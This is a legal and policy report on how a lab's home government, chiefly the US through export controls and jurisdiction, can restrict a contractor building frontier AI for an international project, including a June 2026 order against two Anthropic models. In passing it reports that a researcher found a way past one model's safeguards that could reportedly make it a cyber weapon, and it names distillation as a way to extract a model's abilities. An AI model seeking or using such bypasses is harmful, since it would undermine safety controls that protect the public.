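# Home-government power over national firms that work for an international technology project

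## What gives a home government power over a lab that works for an international client?

Governments sometimes develop expensive technology together through an international organization, a body that states create by treaty and that has its own legal identity. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual example, and several writers have proposed an equivalent for frontier AI, the most capable AI models of the day. Such an organization can employ its own scientists or hire a private company, which keeps its own staff and legal identity and develops the technology under contract.

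A contractor lab is a company that works for an international body, the client organization, which commissions and pays for the work. Two governments have power over the arrangement. The host state is the country where the client organization has its seat or facilities. The home state is the country whose law governs the lab because the lab is incorporated there, has its headquarters there, or does most of its work there. The organization's own staff normally have immunity from national courts for their official acts, but a contractor's employees normally do not. The lab remains an ordinary company under the law of its home state, whoever its client is.

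### Proposals to hire a lab

The most explicit plan for an international project to hire labs is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organization Forethought. The paper outlines a treaty body to build AGI, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The body would contract out development to one or more companies (the examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all American or American-owned) and would own the resulting models. The plan is modeled on Intelsat, the international organization behind the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) discusses Intelsat at length.

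In this plan the US holds 52% of the votes and hosts half the computing power. Choosing the lab is a major decision that takes two-thirds of the votes, so no lab could be chosen against US opposition. The lab's home government would therefore also be the client's largest member, and the other members would have the most to fear from its power over the lab. Forethought worries that the US might seize the project's data centres once AGI exists. It proposes kill switches that every founding member could use, and encrypted model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) split among the founding members. These safeguards apply to machines and files, and do not change what the US government may lawfully order an American company to do.

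*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) also builds on existing firms, through a US-led partnership of the American government, its allies and leading AI companies. Other plans would do more of the work in-house. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a group of middle-sized powers recruit its own researchers and use as little foreign-owned computing power as possible, in case American or Chinese suppliers restrict or cut off service. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) combines outside research programmes with in-house teams, partly on the grounds that close in-house work is essential for security. *My recent lecture at Berkeley* (Brundage) treats the choice between starting from scratch and building on private industry as an open design question.

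### An invented example

An invented case makes the legal positions easier to compare. A treaty organization with 20 member states has its seat in a European host state. It hires a US lab, which puts 300 people on the project, 200 in the US and 100 at the organization's seat. US export law defines a "foreign person" as anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. By that definition, 60 of the lab's people in the US and 30 of its people at the seat are foreign persons. The organization has 50 staff of its own. One copy of the model weights is in the US and one is at the seat.

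### The grounds of authority

*The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) sets out the standard legal terms for a state's powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct, jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority of courts to apply the law, and jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance with it. To prescribe, a state needs some recognized link to what it wants to regulate.

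A home government's clearest source of power over a lab is territory. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a summary of the law that US courts often consult, lists conduct within a country's territory first among the grounds for regulation, along with persons and things present there. The US can therefore regulate all 200 lab employees in the US, including the 60 foreign persons, as well as the US copy of the weights and the computers that hold it.

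A state may also make rules for its nationals abroad. The United States can therefore regulate the American citizens among the 70 employees at the seat who are not foreign persons. Its link to the permanent residents among them is weaker. Two states can have valid claims over the same person at the same time. For example, a French engineer in the lab's California office is subject to US law because she works there and to French law because of her nationality.

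Companies have a nationality too, and the International Court of Justice (1970) considered how to determine it in its *Barcelona Traction* judgment. The company was incorporated in Canada and did business in Spain, and according to Belgium, most of its shares were in Belgian hands. When Spanish measures ruined the company, Belgium sued Spain on the shareholders' behalf. The Court held that only Canada had the right to bring the claim, because the traditional tests of a company's nationality are its place of incorporation and registered office. It added that more than 50 years of business outside Canada had not weakened the company's tie to that country. By the same tests, the lab in the example would stay American even if the client supplied all its revenue or the 20 member states bought most of its shares.

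The case concerned diplomatic protection, a state's right to bring a claim against another state for an injury to one of its nationals, and the Court did not rule on who may regulate a company. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982), a protest from the forerunner of the European Union, argued that the judgment reflects a general principle and used it against the US regulations. This was one side's argument in a dispute over European companies with American owners or licensors. But nobody disputed that the US could regulate a company incorporated in the US, and the example relies only on that point.

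If the US government mistreats the lab, the only state with a clear right to complain on the lab's behalf through diplomatic protection is the US itself. Some lawyers have argued that the shareholders' state may step in when a company's own state wrongs it. The International Court of Justice mentioned this theory but did not decide whether it is sound. The Court also observed that a person who works for an international organization can be protected by both their national state and the organization at once.

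The fourth ground is that American law applies to certain items even when they are abroad, a practice many other governments have resisted. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. According to *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as it stood in April 2026, the EAR apply to everything in the US, to US-origin items "wherever located", and to some foreign-made items that contain or derive from American ones. An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence, and the EAR do not cover published software.

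The European Communities rejected this basis for jurisdiction in 1982, arguing that goods and technology have no nationality and that no known rule of international law lets a state regulate people abroad because of the things they hold. The US has continued to claim this power in the four decades since. For a contractor lab, it mostly supplements the power the US already has to regulate the company. It matters more for the copy of the weights at the project's seat, and it does not depend on who employs the scientists. Abecassis and colleagues concede that their project, which would have its own researchers, would in practice run on US-made chips.

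| Part of the example | Ground open to the US | Standing of that ground |
|---|---|---|
| The lab as a company | Incorporation and territory | Generally accepted |
| 200 lab employees in the US | Territory | Generally accepted |
| 70 lab employees at the seat who are not foreign persons | Nationality, for the citizens | Generally accepted |
| 30 foreign persons at the seat | None over them personally | Orders can go through their employer |
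| Weights in the US | Territory | Generally accepted |
| Weights at the seat | US origin | Contested |
| The organization's 50 staff | Nationality, for any US citizens | Accepted, but immunity may block legal process |

States sometimes claim power on other grounds, such as threats to their security from abroad or foreign conduct with substantial effects at home. The European Communities counted both among the less accepted grounds. A government needs them mainly to regulate people and companies with no closer tie to the country. Ryngaert, for example, asks whether clearing a dollar payment through an American bank account connects a foreign company closely enough to the US. The connection is clear for a lab that is incorporated and headquartered in the country and has two-thirds of its project team there.

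### From rule to obedience

A state can make rules for people abroad, but its officials normally cannot use force to apply them in another country without that country's consent. If the US ordered the lab to stop work at the seat, for example, American officials could not enter the building and switch off the computers unless the host country agreed.

American officials can serve the order at the lab's headquarters, where its executives, bank accounts and most of its equipment are. They can fine the company, freeze its money or prosecute its managers. The managers then tell the 100 employees in Europe to stop. The 30 foreign persons among them may be outside American authority as individuals, but their employer is subject to it. They could resign, and the client could try to hire them, but it would then have 30 people instead of 300.

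The copy of the weights at the organization's seat is harder for the US to recover. If that copy is on the organization's own servers, the US cannot get it back by giving the lab an order. But the US can forbid the lab to update the model, repair it or explain how it works, and a client that hired the lab because it lacked the expertise itself would soon miss that help.

In the 1982 dispute, the US had much less leverage than it has over a lab based in the US. Washington wanted to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline from Siberia. Their factories and managers were in Europe, so the threat was mainly commercial. A company that disobeyed could lose its export privileges in the US. The European Communities complained that even this was enough to press companies into carrying out American trade policy. A lab whose directors live in the US has much more to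 lose than access to a market. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* notes that a government can forcibly take control of an AI company that is becoming extremely powerful, or threaten to.

The lab could challenge an order in court, but it would be a US court applying US law. Federal judges presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise, so a vague statute might not cover the lab's work in Europe. The interests of the client and the host state would carry less weight. The 1987 Restatement said that international law forbids a state to regulate unreasonably where other states have a stake. Its 2018 successor reduced this rule to a principle for interpreting US statutes. Ryngaert agrees that state practice does not support the older view, but he argues that general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality still require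 some regard for other countries. He also notes that US courts follow a federal statute even when it plainly conflicts with international law.

### Why a contract does not help

A client cannot remove the home government's power over a lab through its contract with that lab. The contract could name the host state's law as the governing law and send all disputes to arbitrators in Geneva, but these clauses cover only matters between the two parties, such as what the lab owes, what counts as a breach, and how much the loser pays. Export controls and security orders are commands from a government to a company, and the government's authority to issue them does not come from a contract it never signed.

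The US government has used contracts to extend its authority abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), since the early 1950s any sale or licence of American technology abroad had required a clause binding the buyer to US rules on resale. The 1982 regulations relied partly on such clauses. The European Communities objected that a private agreement cannot give a state regulatory power that international law denies it. By the same reasoning, a lab and its client probably could not use a contract to remove the home government's authority over the lab.

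Suppose the US forbids a delivery that the contract requires. If the lab obeys, arbitrators might well find it in breach and award damages, and a court in the host state might refuse to accept the American order as an excuse. The European Communities expected US courts, in the reverse case, to disregard a foreign export ban in a private lawsuit because it offended American public policy. The BIS text also states that complying with the EAR does not relieve anyone of duties under foreign law. But the lab would still face prosecution at home if it delivered, and most managers would rather pay damages than go to prison.

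Signing early does not protect the client either. The 1982 rules applied to contracts that companies were already performing, which was one of the main European grievances. A client that signs a five-year contract with a US lab is therefore exposed to any change in American law during those five years. A treaty promise from the US government would protect the client more than any promise from the lab, although Congress could still override the treaty in American courts by passing a statute that plainly contradicts it.

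## Can export controls stop the lab from delivering its models to the client?

Export controls let a government require a licence for sending certain goods, software or know-how to foreigners, and the government can stop a delivery by refusing the licence. The main rules for a US lab are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which give the Commerce Department ample power to stop the lab from handing over model weights. The department's power is much less certain when the client only uses the model remotely, on the lab's American servers. The department nonetheless claimed that power in June 2026 against the AI company Anthropic, which switched off its two newest models within hours.

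### How the EAR test works

Whether a lab needs a licence depends on what it delivers, how it delivers it, who receives it and what they will use it for.

The statute behind the EAR defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). BIS excludes published material and the results of fundamental research from the EAR. An AI project that published everything it made would therefore face little restriction under export law, but a project that keeps its weights secret cannot use either exclusion.

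Whether a covered item needs a licence depends first on BIS's Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a classification number and its own licence requirements. Covered items that aren't on the list are classed as EAR99, and a company can normally send them to friendly countries without a licence.

Sending an item out of the US in any manner is an export, and sending it on from one foreign country to another is a reexport. Giving technology or source code to a foreign person inside the US also counts as an export. BIS calls this a deemed export and treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

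The client organization is itself a foreign person, because BIS's definition covers "international organizations, foreign governments and any agency or subdivision of a foreign government" as well as individuals and foreign companies. The definition has no exception for organizations the US has joined. If the lab's engineers give source code to the client's staff at a meeting in California, the lab has made an export even though nothing has left the country. An American on the client's staff is not a foreign person herself, but she would be receiving the code for an organization that is. Congress put the same wording into the statute (reproduced by CustomsMobile), so BIS cannot remove international organizations from the definition on its own.

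An organization with 20 member states has no citizenship or permanent residence, and the EAR do not specify which country a deemed export to it goes to. BIS could go by the nationality of the staff who receive the technology or by the country where the organization has its seat, so a careful lab would ask BIS before the meeting which one applies.

Even unlisted items can require a licence because of their intended use, for example when they might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. BIS often applies these rules through an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a stated kind of transaction. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually come before a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes such letters as a fairly regular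 tool for restricting sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The chip designer Nvidia received some as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

A lab that needs a licence applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy Departments review the application. Some exports, including some to certain international bodies, need no application because they qualify for a licence exception.

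### Are model weights on the control list?

The list had an entry for model weights for 22 months, but the government never enforced it. BIS created the entry, 4E091, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule on chips and AI. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

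A companion provision extended the control to weights that anyone trained abroad in a data centre built on controlled American chips, and to later fine-tuned or compressed versions. Even a model that the client's own staff trained at the seat could therefore have come under American export law.

On 13 May 2025, Commerce announced in a press release that it planned to rescind the rule, and it told companies that it would not enforce it. Most companies would have had to start complying two days later, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The law firm Pillsbury notes that companies then had to judge for themselves how much risk to take with a rule that was still on the books. Two papers date the rescission too early. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that BIS rescinded the rule in May 2025, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor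 Rozenshtein (2026), says that President Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office.

The companion provision was still in the official text on 7 April 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed entry 4E091 with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), the same rule deleted the companion provision and the EAR's definition of "model weights".

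As of December 2026, the Commerce Control List has no entry written for model weights. A lab's weights are probably EAR99 unless another entry covers them. The entry's repeal gives a client only limited reassurance, because Commerce did not need that entry to stop Anthropic in June.

### Sending the weights to the seat

In the invented example, sending the second copy of the weights to the seat in Europe is an export, even if a lab employee with an American passport flies there with it on a drive.

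The client cannot avoid the rule by collecting the weights in California. Rozenshtein regards weights as the technology itself, and Harvard Law Review agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. If so, handing them to the client in California would be a deemed export.

Under the rules of December 2026, the lab could probably send the weights to a friendly European country without a licence. Commerce could change that within a day by sending the lab an is-informed letter, which would require it to get one. If the lab delivers a new version every three months and the letter arrives after the second, the client keeps those two versions but doesn't get a third until Commerce grants a licence.

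The copies already in Europe would also stay under the EAR as US-origin items. Moving the client's copy to a data centre in another member state would be a reexport. Commerce would find it hard to punish the client for doing this without a licence, but it could easily punish the lab for helping.

The lab could instead train the model at the seat, so that no finished weights cross the Atlantic. This has looked more attractive since November 2026, because using American chips no longer brings the resulting weights under the EAR. But the EAR still cover foreign technology if controlled American technology accounts for more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for a few destinations that face the strictest US controls. The company has to calculate this share itself and file a report before relying on the result.

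If a US lab brings its training methods, its code and an earlier model to Europe, there is no obvious way to calculate what share of the new model's value they account for. Only controlled American technology counts toward that share, so it may be small at present. It would grow if BIS added more of what the lab brings to its list of controlled technology.

### Engineers' help

A client that has the weights still needs people to explain and improve them. Information the lab's engineers share with the client can itself count as technology under the EAR, which treat a conversation much like a file transfer.

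At the organization's seat, export controls depend partly on the listener's nationality. If a lab engineer in Switzerland explains controlled training methods to a Brazilian member of the client's staff, BIS treats this as a reexport to Brazil, with some exceptions. The invented organization has 50 staff from up to 20 countries, so one seminar could amount to 20 reexports. The lab would need a licence only where the technology is on the list for one of those countries or a letter covers it, but it would have to know what each session disclosed and who attended. The same logic applies to the lab's own foreign employees.

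The EAR mostly regulate items rather than labour, so an engineer who replaces faulty machines or restarts a failed training run without disclosing any technology may not need a licence. The main exception is that Americans may not support the spread of weapons of mass destruction or missiles, even when no American item is involved. The government would probably need some other power to stop ordinary maintenance.

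### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In a third arrangement, the weights stay on the lab's servers in the US, and the client sends questions over the internet and receives answers. For years American companies assumed this kind of service needed no export licence.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, signed by the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, covering two of its models. Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos 5 to a small group because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had just released a restricted version, Claude Fable 5, to the public. The letter required a licence to export or reexport either model, or to transfer it within a foreign country. It also required a licence before any foreign person could have access, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the US. HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave the company 90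 minutes to comply.

The letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets BIS require a licence for any item under the EAR when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain it.

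Neither ground fits the letter well. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreign persons everywhere, so even a British hospital needed a licence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for concern, but says that nobody had ever used these grounds for a worldwide licence requirement. Four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned the other ground in Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had carried out the interagency review and given the public notice that the same section of the statute requires before the government identifies a technology for control.

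The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the danger. A researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the government about it, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said that the method could turn Fable into a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method was narrow and had turned up only a few minor flaws. It also said that the government already knew about these flaws and that other public models could find them.

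Anthropic objected to the letter but obeyed it. It could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) carried the company's statement that night. In it, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set by statute. Compliance would be technically easier for a lab with one international client, because the lab would know which accounts belonged to the client and could cut off only those.

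Allied governments had little influence over the order. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reported that British officials had asked the White House for an exemption but had achieved little by 15 June, because officials in Washington worried about the security risks of letting the technology leave the country. Britain's AI minister said that the country had not learned to take this threat to its sovereignty as seriously as others. The following month, a parliamentary committee warned that British scientists could lose access to such technologies "at a whim" (Times Higher Education, *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'*, 2026).

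On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed access to Mythos 5 without a licence for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the partners as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that it did so after reviewing the national security concerns.

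An international organization that relied on these models would have lost them for at least 18 days. The first letter would have covered it as a foreign person, and the second helped only organizations on the list. The US could have listed a client that it belonged to and trusted, but the other members' access would then have depended on an American decision.

The Commerce Department made that decision alone. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He explained that is-informed letters, unlike licence decisions, do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments (S&P Global, 2026). The State Department might be expected to speak up for a client that was a treaty organization the US had joined, but Commerce could act without its agreement.

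Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of going to court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, a US company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. For the same reason, a client that sued over a short ban might lose weeks of work and never get a ruling on whether the ban was lawful.

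### Is remote use an export?

In January 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing power over a network falls outside the EAR, and it issued further opinions on remote services in 2011 and 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes the resulting position. A company could keep software on a US server and let foreigners use it, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Someone who types a question into Fable and reads the answer meets those conditions.

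The wording of the EAR also supports this view. Inside the US, access counts as a deemed export only if it releases technology or source code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that merely being able to access technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The definition also leaves out object code, the version of a program that computers run and people can hardly read. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code, but BIS does not treat this possibility as a release. The same reasoning would seem to protect access to a model, though it helps a client less outside the US, where sending even object code is an ordinary export.

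Critics of the letter also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. The critics argue that Congress would not need to grant this power if BIS already had it. This is fairly weak evidence, since legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

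Commerce could reply that a model differs from ordinary software because users can extract its abilities through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this. But the EAR regulate releases that happen, and most users never distil anything. The argument would be stronger against a client that uses the model on a large scale and has its own computers for training.

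Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that an answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. The lab clearly releases an answer to the person who asked for it, so this argument does not require settling the dispute about access. But it covers only dangerous answers, so to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that the lab's filters cannot reliably stop them. The June letter did not include any such evidence. It listed the two models but not the controlled items that their answers might help someone build.

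The case against the letter is stronger on the existing texts. That may not help a client much, because the lab has to decide whether to obey long before a judge rules on whether it was required to. Anthropic had 90 minutes to decide. Kessler later told Congress that companies know BIS has tools "to limit the dissemination of the models" if they do not cooperate with the government's voluntary review of new models.

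The government could also strengthen its position. Mayer Brown points out that BIS could put AI models into a temporary class on the control list, meant for items it has not yet classified permanently. That would settle whether a model is a controlled item, but not whether using one remotely is an export. The November 2026 chip rule did not settle the question of remote use either. It restricts sending advanced chips to data centres that serve Chinese companies, and BIS presented it as a measure about remote access to chips and servers, not AI models.

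The Treasury Department has separate sanctions powers, which it already uses to restrict some cloud services for Russia. According to Harvard Law Review, these powers are an even weaker basis for an order like the one in June, partly because Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

A client can improve its legal position by asking for less access. If it only sends questions to the model and reads the answers, it is close to the customers in BIS's old opinions. This kind of access is the easiest to defend in court, but the lab can also switch it off most easily. An international project would probably want more, such as the training code, the results of internal tests or the right to inspect the weights. Each of these would make the client less dependent on the lab, but would also look more like a release of technology.

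### Labs in other countries

Governments elsewhere also control exports of technology, but they differ on whether showing it to a foreigner at home counts as an export.

| Lab's home | Sending weights to a seat abroad | Showing technology to the client inside the home country | Remote use of a model on servers at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Export | Deemed export | Disputed |
| China | Export | Covered | Not clearly settled |
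| UK | Export | Generally not covered, except for some weapons-related transfers | Not clearly settled |
| EU | Export only if the seat is outside the EU | Generally not covered | Not clearly settled |

China's rules are the closest to the American ones. Its Export Control Law of 2020 applies when controlled items leave the country and when Chinese citizens or companies provide them to foreign organizations or individuals. The government can place temporary controls of up to two years on unlisted items. It also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with permission. In August 2020, while the US was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added personalized recommendation technology to that catalogue, which gave the government a say over whether a sale could include TikTok's algorithm. The government could likewise restrict a Chinese lab's technology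 in the middle of a deal with an international client.

British law controls the electronic transfer of listed technology out of the UK. The government can also notify a company that it needs a licence for an unlisted item, mainly because of concerns about weapons of mass destruction or military use in a country under an arms embargo. The National Security and Investment Act can apply even if the technology does not cross a border. In 2022 the government used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. It might be able to use the same power if a British lab tried to transfer weights or intellectual property to an international client.

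The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation defines exports to include sending software or technology electronically outside the EU, or making it available electronically to people there. The second part of that definition might cover hosted software more readily than the American definition does, although someone who only receives a model's answers never gets the software itself. National authorities issue the licences and can also require them for unlisted items, on grounds similar to the British ones. Member states can add their own controls for reasons of public security.

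Within the EU, most listed items can move freely, and only the most sensitive ones need a licence. A French lab that sent model weights to a project in Germany would therefore not normally be exporting them, but it would be if the project were based in Geneva.

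## Can the home government decide who may work on the project?

A US lab may need a licence before it shows a foreign employee the technology she works on. The government can take her off the project by refusing the licence, without ending her employment or revoking her visa. Separate, much narrower rules restrict the work Americans do abroad.

### Foreign staff in the United States

The deemed-export rule applies when technology or source code is released, whether between colleagues in the same office or between the lab and its client. Under the BIS text in force in August 2026, a release happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology, or when people exchange it orally or in writing. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's researchers, gives demonstrations, briefings and site visits as examples. Handing over a password also needs a licence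 if the lab knows that the recipient will use it to open technology she is not allowed to see.

The rule covers every foreign person in the country, and BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* mention tourists, students and even diplomats.

BIS goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an Indian engineer who becomes a British citizen counts as British even if she keeps her Indian citizenship. The lab needs a licence to show her a technology if it would need one to send that technology to the UK.

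Model weights are probably unlisted as of December 2026, so most foreign employees can work with them freely. A new entry on the control list could change that, but the Biden administration generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because of the effect on American business, according to Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House (Schneider 2026, *Emergency Pod*). The June 2026 letter to Anthropic had no such exemption and covered the company's own foreign employees.

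### Foreign staff at the seat

Showing controlled technology to someone from a third country at the project's seat can count as a reexport, but BIS exempts many of these releases. An organization abroad that may lawfully receive a technology can share it with people from any country to which the US would allow the export without a licence. It can also share the technology with permanent employees who are nationals only of countries on a list of close US partners, if it does so in one of those countries or the US. To share it with other permanent employees, the organization must take precautions, such as relying on a security clearance from the host government or screening the employee for regular travel to, or business ties with, countries under a US arms embargo.

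Once a client had a licence, these exemptions could save it from applying separately for many of its staff. A scientist on loan from a national institute for six months would usually not qualify, because the exemptions require permanent employment, which normally means a job of at least a year. The exemptions also don't help the lab's foreign employees in California, because they cover only releases by an organization outside the US.

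### The stricter rules for arms

The State Department uses the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) to control the weapons and related items on its Munitions List. A general-purpose AI model probably falls outside the list, but a version built for military use might not.

The arms rules are stricter for people with more than one nationality. Under *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*, a release counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now has permanent residence. *22 C.F.R. § 120.51* applies the same test to releases abroad. The Indian-born British engineer would count as both British and Indian, even if she had given up her Indian citizenship 20 years ago.

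The rules on defense articles also cover labour. The definition in eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service* includes any assistance to a foreign person in designing, producing, repairing or using a defense article, whether in the US or abroad. An engineer who restarts a failed training run for a foreign client without disclosing anything probably needs no licence under the EAR, but she would need one if the model were a defense article.

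Americans who work abroad need the State Department's permission to provide defense services, even to their own foreign employer. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, guidance from September 2024 requires authorization for each recipient, including the employer's suppliers and customers. The government has applied these rules to computer work. ArentFox Schiff's *US Individuals Providing Defense Services Abroad Need a State Department License* describes a case in which Americans without authorization helped foreign clients with two systems for breaking into computers remotely. A lab whose model can find and exploit software flaws would want legal advice before tailoring it for a client's military users.

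### Why the research exclusions seldom help

Scientists from dozens of countries work together at American universities without a licence for every conversation, largely because export controls exclude published material and fundamental research. BIS defines fundamental research as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons.

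A contract for a secret model fails that definition as soon as the lab signs it. Under the exclusion, the client may review a manuscript only to protect patent rights, if this delays publication only briefly, or to make sure that it does not reveal confidential information the client supplied. If a clause lets the client hold back a paper because the findings are dangerous, the results come under the EAR until every restriction has expired or the client has lifted it.

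A project could split its work and let an open group publish all its findings on a topic such as how to test models for dangerous abilities. Foreign researchers in that group could discuss their results with anyone. But the exclusion doesn't cover controlled technology used to produce those results. If the group needed the secret weights to run its tests, its foreign members would need the same licence as everyone else.

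### A licence requirement for every nationality

Suppose Commerce sends the lab in the invented example a letter like the one Anthropic received, requiring a licence before any foreign person can access the project's model or its technology.

Of the lab's 300 people, 90 lose access at once. They are the 60 foreign persons among its 200 people in the US and the 30 among its 100 people at the seat. The 30 include any nationals of the host state, because a letter worded like the June one covers transfers within a foreign country as well as reexports. The exemptions for staff abroad would not help them, because each applies only if the employer may already receive the technology, and under the letter the employer needs a new licence for that.

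The other 70 at the seat can keep using the copy already there, because BIS does not treat sharing technology within one foreign country as a transfer if everyone sharing it is not a foreign person. They would have to keep their 30 colleagues out of meetings and off the system, and ensure that the client's technicians had no means of opening the files.

They might even receive updates from California. BIS exempts unclassified technology from the export rules if it stays encrypted from sender to recipient, no third party gets the key, and nobody deliberately stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. A lab would want BIS to confirm that the exemption applied before relying on it, since the letter might contain stricter terms.

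The client would be paying the 70 to work in its building, but they could not hand over their work for it to use. Giving the client's staff a new version of the weights or explaining a training method to them would release the technology to a foreign person. Giving the client the model would also change the model's end user, which BIS counts as a transfer. All 50 of the client's staff would lose access, including any Americans, because the organization is itself a foreign person.

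American export controls may not cover some technology that the 70 create in Europe. Whether they do depends mainly on how much of the technology's value comes from controlled American technology, and BIS's guidelines for that calculation leave out controls under part 744 of the EAR. According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce framed its letter to Anthropic under that part. But the EAR also cover some foreign-made items regardless of their American share, including some direct products of American technology or software. The client might be free to use a truly new technique that fell outside those rules. An improved version of the lab's existing model is a much harder case, because it is still largely the American item named in the letter.

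### A requirement limited to a few countries

Export controls more often single out particular countries. Suppose Commerce requires a licence only for nationals of a few listed countries, none of which is a member of the organization. By most recent citizenship or residence, 12 of the lab's 60 foreign persons in the US come from those countries, as do 4 of the 30 at the seat and 2 of the client's 50 staff. Another 8, 3 and 2 people in these groups, respectively, were once citizens of a listed country but have since become citizens of another country, such as Canada.

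| Who needs a licence | Lab staff in the US who lose access | Lab staff at the seat who lose access | Client staff who lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every foreign person | 60 of 200 | 30 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| Listed countries, by most recent citizenship or residence | 12 of 200 | 4 of 100 | 2 of 50 |
| Listed countries, counting past citizenships too | 20 of 200 | 7 of 100 | 4 of 50 |

The lab loses 16 people instead of 90, and the client still gets its model. Under the nationality test from the arms rules, it loses 27. Naturalized Americans keep their access under either test because they are not foreign persons.

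The client's figures in the last two rows depend on BIS treating the organization as belonging to an unlisted country, which the EAR do not settle. The figures would also change greatly if a listed country joined. The lab might then need a licence for anything it delivered to the organization, and scientists from that country could be the only people on site not allowed to read the results.

### What happens when the model has a safety fault?

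Rozenshtein points out that a control on model weights could shut out some of the researchers a company needs to fix the problem that worries the government. The averages in the example understate this risk because foreign specialists are not spread evenly across teams. Losing 30% of a team slows it down, but if four of the five engineers who maintain the safety filters are foreign persons, the control would leave only one to maintain them.

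The other four could still help a little. They could probably tell their American colleague what they remember about the filters and suggest things to try, because she is allowed to receive the technology. But she would not be allowed to show them the code, or any test results that revealed how the covered model works, and few engineers could repair a complicated system quickly that way.

The argument is weaker if officials fear that an insider will steal the model's weights, because limiting the number of people with access responds directly to that danger, although citizenship is a crude guide to who might steal them. The June dispute, however, was about a way around a model's safeguards, a fault that somebody has to repair.

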